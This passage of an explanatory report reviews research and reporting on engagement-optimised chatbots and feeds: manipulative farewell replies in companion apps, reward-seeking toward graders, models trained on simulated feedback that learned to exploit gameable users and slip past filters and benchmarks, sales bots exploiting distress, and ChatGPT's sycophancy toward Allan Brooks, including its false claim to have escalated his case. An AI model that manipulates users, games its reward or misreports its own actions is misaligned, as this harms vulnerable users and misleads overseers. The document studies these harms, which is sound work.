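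The researchers then collected replies to 1,200 farewells on six companion apps, 200 on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers checked each reply for six emotional tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. They found at least one tactic in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37% across the five. They found none in the replies from the sixth app, a well-being app called Flourish.

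To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or with one of five manipulative messages based on those in the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines results from both experiments.

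| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
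| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper reports that the largest effect was up to 14 times as much engagement. The ratio is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. The most effective message kept people for an extra 80 seconds. It also strongly prompted a reply, since people who are told there is one more thing will want to know what it is.

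The researchers found that curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Some were polite to the chatbot even when it used the most forceful tactics, and one suggested maybe talking again after eight in the evening. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not require a long relationship.

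The last column of the table only partly supports the argument that manipulation drives users away. Grabbing and pleading made people much more likely to say they would quit, but the hint did not. A company that tested these six replies by counting messages would keep the hint, and its figures on people leaving might give it no reason to reconsider. The experiment used a fictional app and a single exchange, so it doesn't show how people would react to the same trick every night for a month.

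This evidence shows that the tactics affect what people do, but not that engagement training produced them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they came from optimisation, the developers' instructions or a side effect of training. Chai had published its work on engagement in 2023, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. A language model could also learn possessive behaviour from characters in fiction, without any data on which users stayed. Flourish did not use the tactics, which shows that companion apps can do without them, but the reason could be its different purpose or business model.

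A chatbot can also try to bring back people who have left. Meta tested chatbots that follow up on earlier conversations, partly to retain users. A system like that could learn from unanswered messages and keep the openings that got the most replies, as the invented language app did with its two reminders. Unlike the app, it could keep writing new openings and draw on what the user had said. An opening that mentions Mara's sister might get a reply when "Your lesson is ready" would not. That gives a company a reason to build such a loop, but it is not evidence that Meta's chatbots learned to exploit anyone.

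### Learning to please the grader

The heart-trained chatbot learned a specific habit. A model might instead learn a more general strategy, called reward-seeking, of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because earning reward and helping the user usually look the same.

If a model believes that its grader prefers one style of computer code and starts writing in that style, it may be chasing the reward, or it may assume that the user wants the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by making the two preferences conflict. The researchers train the model further on invented documents that present as fact that the grader wants one style and the user another, then check whose preference it follows.

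They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more often with the grader. This suggests that engagement training carries a risk beyond learned habits like saying "bye". A reward-seeking chatbot that believed its grader counted return visits might try ways of getting them that had never earned a reward in training. But the study was about graders in general and did not test whether a model would upset anyone to get a better score. The closest evidence comes from training on simulated users, where some models learned to give harmful replies to the few who rewarded this.

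### Do people come back because it helps them?

Companies can reasonably reply that people return to things that are useful. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Chai's results give this some support, since avoiding replies that users rejected improved retention more than prolonging conversations did. Han and colleagues also found that hearts generally aligned with helpfulness, although they tended to conflict with safety. A company that ignored return visits would miss an important sign that its product was bad.

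Return visits are a better guide to a chatbot's value when users can check its answers. A programmer finds out quickly whether the code runs, and will stop using a chatbot whose code doesn't. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother may never find out if the advice was bad, and the advice itself may have convinced them that it was good. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that left people less willing to make up with someone was also the one they wanted to use again. Vulnerable users also have more to lose from bad personal advice than from bad code.

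After the April update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training and the model's instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later added that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when tests on users looked good. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", which could cover almost any target unless the company also publishes how it measures health.

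GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Experts who compared the two judged GPT-5 safer, but some users found it colder and felt that they had lost a friend. According to four employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI could compete by making the chatbot more useful, and nothing in the report shows that it chose to bring the flattery back. But the episode suggests that a safer chatbot can be less appealing, at least for a while, and that OpenAI was watching that appeal closely.

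## Do these systems single out vulnerable people?

In simulations, training on user feedback has produced chatbots that behave badly only with the few users who reward that behaviour. Such a chatbot would be much harder to catch than the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered so many people that complaints forced OpenAI to withdraw it within days. The evidence from real products is weaker. Some vulnerable people do see more harmful material in feeds and adverts, but it is often unclear whether the system selected it for them or they went looking for it.

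Intent varies too. A fraudster may look for lonely people on purpose, but nobody meant the hypothetical language app to single out people who can't sleep.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on the approval of simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and is tiny by the standards of 2026. They built four services in which a harmful reply could earn approval:

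| Service | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something like drinking, gambling or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking software fails, and the user can't see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
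| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the good examples and fewer like the bad ones, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

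At first, all the simulated users were gameable, meaning they gave positive feedback to replies that harmed them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful.

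Many real people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist than encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The chatbot received notes about each person, including their age, job and history. It could infer from these notes that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it, and that everyone else made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving the others appropriate advice.

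These notes came close to labelling the people to exploit. In further tests, with half of the users gameable, the researchers took this help away:

- When the user's message made it fairly clear who was gameable, the chatbot learned to exploit them faster than it had from the notes.
- When the message gave only faint clues, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one exchange but had no trouble after two.
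- When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to find out by talking. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
- When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to exploit people who liked red.

In the last test the chatbot, like the language app, needed only a detail that correlated with users giving the right feedback, not a concept of vulnerability. Deleting medical information from users' records would therefore not guarantee their safety.

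### Why 20 users out of 1,000 can matter

The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it is not an estimate of how many real people are gameable. An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group can affect what a model learns. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are gameable. The other 980 rate a candid reply 7 and a harmful one 2, while the gameable users rate the candid reply 4 and the harmful one 9.

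| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the 980 | Rating from the 20 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
| Harmful with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Harmful only with the 20 | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

The last average is (980 × 7 + 20 × 9) ÷ 1,000. It is the highest that these two replies can produce, but only 0.1 points higher than the average for candour. This small difference can still matter because the training method works on individual conversations. In a batch of 160, about three would involve gameable users. A harmful reply to any of them would be rated 9, which would put it at the top of the batch, among the ten that serve as good examples.

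The company would see nothing wrong in its figures. Average satisfaction would rise slightly, and the lowest ratings would disappear, because the only people who had given less than a 7 were the ones who disliked candour. Sceptics expect harmed users to complain or leave, but in this example they are the most satisfied customers. Reading a random sample of 100 conversations might not help much either. On average two would involve gameable users, and the chance that none would is:

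0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

The same ratings also make targeting difficult. A harmful reply gains 5 points if the user is gameable and loses 5 if not, so it raises the expected score only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Since there are 49 other users for every gameable one, a clue can establish that only if it is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. Mara's message that she can't sleep would fall far short, because many people who want honest advice can't sleep either.

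Milder harm can raise a chatbot's average rating even when it is less certain that a user is gameable. If flattery lowers ratings by half a point with most people and raises them by 2 points with gameable ones, it raises the average once the chance that someone is gameable passes 20%. A clue about 12 times as common among gameable people as among others is enough to reach that threshold. A chatbot trained on such ratings might therefore flatter a fairly wide group and seriously harm only the few people it could confidently identify as gameable.

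### Remedies and tests that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety-training data into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers then used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected replies as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every service. In the therapy and politics services, the filter caught most blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones. In the booking service, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. The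 filter often missed this, although its input showed that the booking had failed and its instructions warned about hiding errors.

Public safety tests were no better at revealing the problem. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users in training were gameable, the scores did not change. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy chatbot much less harmful. The benchmarks consist of general questions, and the chatbot behaved well unless the conversation contained signs that the user was gameable. A judge model could detect blatant harm in conversations like those used for training, but outsiders don't have access to those conversations.

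The experiment showed a chatbot finding gameable users, not creating them, so it provides less support for the fear that chatbots will plan ahead to make people vulnerable. In theory, a longer horizon gives a system more incentive to change its users. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to 10 steps and saw no large increase in harm compared with one or two. Training became unstable at that length, so a better method might produce a different result.

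### Larger models and real people

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and politics services and trained 11 models with up to 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to them than to the other users.

In the therapy service, larger models generally exploited gameable users less. The correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model exploited them less than every smaller one. In the advice and politics services, larger models generally exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

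To find out why, the researchers changed the advice service step by step to resemble the therapy service. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The results came close to those for therapy only when the instructions also described the user as vulnerable and both groups wrote in the same style. Larger models seemed better at following an explicit warning, but also better at detecting and exploiting a user's wish for validation. This is worrying for general-purpose chatbots because they constantly receive cues from how people write but are rarely told that someone is vulnerable.

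The study also gives some reasons for optimism. Safety training protected the larger therapy models, while two medium-sized models without it did about as badly as the smallest chatbots. The training method compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn a harmful reply only if it already produced such replies fairly often, whereas picking the best and worst of 160 conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, lets a single rare reply into the training data. Asking users questions, a harmless way to please them, also raised ratings in both the therapy and advice services.

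The researchers found it hard to predict which models would go wrong. Several models treated both groups alike before training but differently afterwards, and most of the seven safety benchmarks they checked were little help.

Both studies used simulated users. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and could be unethical. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. That result makes the basic mechanism more credible, but it does not show that models single out vulnerable people.

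### When a business sets the goal

A business can also lead a chatbot to exploit people through instructions alone, without training it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested this on 15 models, some of them very recent. In one scenario, an airline passenger choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund mentions that money is extremely tight. With no sales goal, the chatbot recommended the refund all 20 times. With hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the passenger's tight finances as the reason.

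The researchers wrote 540 such scenarios and in each asked a model to promote the option it would not have recommended on its own. Each customer's message came in two versions, one revealing a vulnerability and the other stating the opposite, such as having plenty of money. Comparing the responses to the two versions helps distinguish exploiting the vulnerability from a general tendency to use whatever the customer mentions.

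Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the business's choice, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. In the nine open models, the sales goal raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for well-off ones, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. In the newest Gemini model tested, these differences were 21.6 and 19.4 points. Other vulnerabilities had less effect. Across the open models, having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who knew more.

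Two OpenAI models show that this behaviour is avoidable. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the business's choice in at most about 2% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 31% of replies when the instructions only stated the goal, but it put less pressure on customers who were short of money. It advised one of them not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

The test shows that most of the models can already use a person's distress as a sales argument. A system rewarded for sales would presumably need little trial and error to find that tactic. However, the test used single replies to invented customers and did not measure whether real people would follow the advice. The models also learned nothing during the test, so it does not show a feedback loop.

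An outside auditor could often spot exploitative sales talk without being able to tell who was responsible. Jiang and colleagues trained software that could distinguish it from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the business had told a chatbot to hide its goal, the software did little better than chance at telling whether the business or the model was responsible for the sales talk.

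### How three chatbots responded to distress

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages into five types, including inner distress and requests for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven, including advice, follow-up questions and agreement.

They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain observed behaviour, to estimate how likely each type of reply was after each type of message. This method can't reveal what a company trained its chatbot to do. Overall, the estimates predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts of past replies, though the estimates did better where data were scarce.

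The clearest result comes from a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions. When people expressed inner distress, the chance it would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the last. It increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere, but seldom challenged what they said. The mix of messages users sent did not noticeably change.

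Chu and colleagues worry that the chatbot was doing less to help distressed people think. It might also have asked fewer questions because its memory already held some answers. Meta's heart-trained chatbot asked fewer questions too, but nothing in the GPT-4.1 data connects the decline to a reward for engagement. The decline was an average across participants, so it doesn't show that the chatbot singled anyone out.

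A comparison by psychological risk is more relevant to that question. The researchers grouped users by their scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. When users described distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask high-risk users a follow-up question than low-risk ones. By contrast, Replika was 26 points more likely to ask high-risk users a question when they expressed inner distress, and 13 points less likely to agree with their beliefs. Character.AI showed no clear difference in its replies to distress.

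The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and the groups were small, with only 45 Replika users in total. High-risk users may also send different messages, which would get different replies from any chatbot. So far, the audit provides no good evidence that companion chatbots treat vulnerable people worse than other users.

### What feeds show to unhappy teenagers

Social media feeds have been studied for longer. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then examined a sample of what those teenagers had seen over three months. Reuters reviewed the internal study in October 2025, in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

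For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of the posts they saw showed bodies prominently, included judgements about body types or related to disordered eating. For the others, the figure was 3.3%. If everyone saw the same number of posts, the first group made up about a fifth of the teenagers but saw 43% of this material.

Meta's researchers warned that they could not tell which way causation ran, because unhappy teenagers might seek out such posts. Jenny Radesky, a professor of paediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searches. The two explanations are compatible. A teenager might linger on a post because it upsets her, and a feed that counts the extra seconds as interest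 would show her more posts like it.

Deliberate targeting seems unlikely here, since Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the content it considered potentially unsuitable for teenagers. If Meta can't recognise such posts, it can't easily aim them at anyone or keep them away from vulnerable teenagers. Meta called the study proof of its commitment to improving its products, and said it had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025.

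### Scam adverts and gambling offers

Advertising is a clearer example of a system finding susceptible people without being instructed to. Another Reuters investigation, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes internal Meta documents noting that people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them. The advertising system tries to match adverts to people's interests and treats a click as a sign of interest, but a click on a scam advert may also show that someone is easy to deceive.

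The fraudsters intend the harm, but they don't have to find the victims themselves. The reporting contains no evidence that anyone at Meta set out to send scams to gullible people, but staff knew that personalisation had this effect. Meta estimated that it showed 15 billion high-risk scam adverts a day. It banned advertisers only if its software put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more, and charged other suspected fraudsters higher prices to discourage them. A Meta spokesman said that the documents gave a selective and distorted view, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

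An English gambling case shows how difficult it is to prove targeting in an individual case. The claimant, RTM, describes himself as a recovering gambling addict. In 2017 and 2018, Sky Betting and Gaming tracked him with cookies, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing, which he blames for increasing his gambling and losses. Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025) reports that he won in January 2025 because the company had not obtained his valid consent. The judge accepted that he might have craved the marketing, but found that his addiction had impaired his freedom to agree to it.

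The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), which dealt mainly with what a company must prove to show that somebody consented. The court decided that consent depends on outward actions, such as ticking a box, and not on a person's state of mind (Lopez, 2026, *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*). It held that RTM had consented to the marketing and ordered a new trial of his remaining claims, including his claim that the company used his data unfairly.

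Neither ruling found that the company chose RTM because he was an addict. Even without targeting addicts, an algorithm that predicts who will respond to an offer could rank an addicted gambler highly because he bets often. The Court of Appeal suggested that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something was compromising the person's ability to choose. The new trial could therefore depend on what the company knew or should have known.

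### Company data that would settle the matter

Outsiders can sometimes see what vulnerable people received, but rarely why they received it. A chatbot company could recruit volunteers who complete a depression questionnaire and agree to share their conversations. It could then give their messages and stored notes to two versions of the model, one from before training on user feedback and one from after. Because both versions would receive the same material, any new difference in how the model treats depressed and other users would come from the training. The company would have to report the results for each group, since an overall average could hide the harm.

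A company that runs a feed would need records of whether each post came from a search, an account the user follows or a recommendation. It could also give some unhappy teenagers, chosen at random, a feed that ignores their viewing history. If the share of body-focused posts fell from about 10% towards 3%, personalisation was supplying most of the excess. If the share barely changed, the teenagers were probably finding the posts themselves. An advertising company could delete clicks on suspected scams from the records of half its users, then count how many scam adverts each half saw.

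Experiments like these can show targeting, but not whether anybody intended it. Establishing intent would require the instructions given to the chatbot, the customer categories offered to advertisers, the list of data the algorithm uses, and staff messages about them. An instruction to pressure anxious customers, or the use of a score for likely addiction to choose who gets an offer, would be strong evidence of intent. A system could still treat people differently without either, since the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could identify the people it targeted by their liking for red.

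## How a conversation can amplify delusion or distress

A chatbot can strengthen a delusion through the feedback loop within a conversation, even if it singles no one out and was never trained on engagement. Each reply builds on the chat history, which includes the chatbot's own earlier replies. If it has already agreed with a strange idea, its next reply continues a text in which that idea has support. Training still affects how readily the chatbot agrees in the first place.

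### Shared delusions

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* when two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Dohnány and colleagues, whose 2025 preprint appeared in *Nature Mental Health* in 2026, argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The user voices a belief and the chatbot validates it. The user then becomes more convinced and states the belief more strongly, and this stronger version becomes part of the conversation history that shapes the chatbot's next reply.

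Suppose a user, Mara, tells a chatbot that two new colleagues stopped talking when she walked into the kitchen. The chatbot replies that this sounds deliberate and must have hurt. Its only information about the colleagues comes from Mara, so its agreement adds no evidence. If she takes it as a second opinion anyway, she may look for more signs at work the next day and come back with three. The conversation history then contains four incidents, which she describes as a pattern.

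To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play both sides of 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. They gave the simulated users different levels of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Over ten turns, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This is decent evidence that the model adapts to a paranoid user in unhelpful ways, but hardly evidence about people, since the same agreeable model played the user.

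The researchers expect some people to be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so one agreeable reply might sway them more than it would others. Two of the researchers also report similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British clinics.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He had no history of mental illness. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article, he talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him.

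Those 50 questions show the problem with checking a chatbot's claims within the same conversation. Brooks was sensible to question an extraordinary idea, but the chatbot's input was full of its own earlier enthusiastic replies. According to Longreads, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude at Anthropic, said that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become absurd.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he describes ChatGPT telling Brooks that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die, and urging him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws. Adler also ran the transcripts through classifiers, programs that label text, which OpenAI had developed for research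 with MIT. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Futurism. A chatbot helping with a spreadsheet might also agree with nearly everything, but the agreement here was alarming because ChatGPT was affirming Brooks's belief that he had to save the world.

Brooks escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, as Beatrice Nolan recounts in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). He then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later said it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT had done neither and had no ability to do so, but its claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked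 the company whether that had changed. The false report fits the earlier pattern, because Brooks now wanted somebody to take his complaint seriously and the chatbot told him that somebody would.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. A single case can't show how Brooks would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot. Still, a different chatbot helped end the episode, which is some evidence that the replies mattered.

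### Why careful reasoning may not be enough

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. Even this user can spiral into delusion when talking to a sycophantic chatbot, so being too trusting may not fully explain what happened to Brooks.

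In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous, and in the world of the model they are safe. She starts at 50%. Each conversation consists of up to 100 rounds with four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing each with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of news, each of which may point towards danger or safety.
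3. It mentions one of them. An impartial reply picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, and may make it up.
4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

A piece of news points towards danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Hearing such news should therefore multiply the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. If she starts at even odds and the chatbot mentions a severe allergic reaction, she calculates:

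1 × 1.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%

She is now more likely to voice the fear again, and a sycophantic reply would raise her confidence in it to 69%. Once she has heard 12 more worrying reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral. Her arithmetic is correct throughout, but she counts each reply as fresh evidence even though the chatbot selected it to match what she had said.

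They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any users became convinced of the falsehood. With a fully sycophantic one, half did, and the other half became just as convinced of the truth because they had happened to voice it first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented claims at random also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one did at every level, so the extra harm came from matching the user's views.

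Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not end the problem. The reason lies in the two pieces of news. An impartial chatbot mentions a worrying one 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can mention one to a worried user whenever at least one of the two is worrying, and the chance of that is:

1 − 0.6² = 64%

A worried user therefore hears more news that supports her fear than news that contradicts it, even though all of it is true. A user who says that vaccines are safe fares better because a reassuring report is available 84% of the time. This favours the true belief, so fewer users spiral.

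In the model, warning users about sycophancy also helped. Warned users estimated how sycophantic the chatbot was during the conversation and discounted its replies accordingly. They spiralled much less often than unwarned users, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above that level, they could easily detect the flattery. The truthful sycophantic chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to notice. According to Chandra and colleagues, Brooks also came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but carried on.

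The researchers regard the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a spiral. This seems too strong, because the simulated user can't phone a doctor, ask a sister or close the app, any of which could break the loop. The model shows that a spiral can happen without stupidity or illness, but not how often it does.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could apply to distress. When teenage friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts, psychologists call it co-rumination, and they have linked it to increased anxiety and depression. This can happen without either friend holding delusional beliefs. A chatbot that agrees each night that things are hopeless could have a similar effect, and fatigue would not limit how long it continued.

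### What 19 people's chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, analyses the chat logs of 19 people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The logs, shared by the users or their families, contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. Many of the donors came through a support group. Brooks helped to found a group for people in this position, according to Michigan Public (2026), and helped the researchers to find donors.

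A language model labelled every message for 28 behaviours, such as claiming to be sentient. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. In all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

Romantic messages and claims of sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suspect that such messages keep people talking. An equally plausible explanation is that people who have fallen in love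 with a chatbot both send more romantic messages and talk for longer.

The researchers checked by hand every message labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence, discouraging it in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 17% and a third. In one case, a man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

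### How one message affects the next

Researchers can also use the logs to study who influences whom. Mehta and colleagues took 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions and labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. They estimated four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages.

Each path has a strength, β, and a rate of decay, λ. A delusional message adds one unit of influence, which shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ) before the next message it could affect, and by the same factor before each one after that. On the path from chatbot to user, β is 1.25 and λ is 0.86, so the effect on the user's next message is:

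1.25 × e^(−0.86) ≈ 0.53

This number is an increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so the odds rise by a factor of e^0.53, or about 1.7. For an average participant with no recent delusional messages on either side, the chance that the next message endorses a delusion is about 5%. One delusional message from the chatbot raises it to about 8%.

The same calculation gives the figures below for all four paths. The half-life is the number of messages the influenced party sends before half the influence has faded.

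| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life | Odds for next message | Odds for the one after | Odds for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.25 | × 1.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 2.1 | × 1.7 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.8 | × 1.5 |

A user's delusional message has a large effect on the chatbot's next reply and almost none two replies later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts smaller but fades more slowly.

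The effects of delusional messages add up when they come in quick succession. If the chatbot sends two in a row, the log-odds that the user's next message is delusional rise by 0.53 + 0.22 = 0.75, which multiplies the odds by 2.1. If every chatbot message is delusional, this factor levels off at about 2.5. The user's own delusional messages have a much larger combined effect because their influence lasts longer. After a long run of delusional messages from both sides, the average estimates imply a 72% chance that the user's next message will be delusional. Without the direct influence of the chatbot's messages, the chance would be about 51%.

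Over whole conversations, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own history had raised the odds of a delusional reply at least sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push. If they are right, reducing flattery would solve only part of the problem. A chatbot would also have to be able to abandon its earlier claims, which ChatGPT failed to do through Brooks's 50 requests for a reality check.

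### Why this falls short of proof

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model without the path from chatbot to user. This version represents the idea that chatbots only echo delusions people already have, and it fitted the logs clearly worse. The chatbot's messages help to predict what the user will write next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages can predict. This counts against the idea that chatbots only echo delusions, but it does not establish that the chatbot's messages cause the change in what users write.

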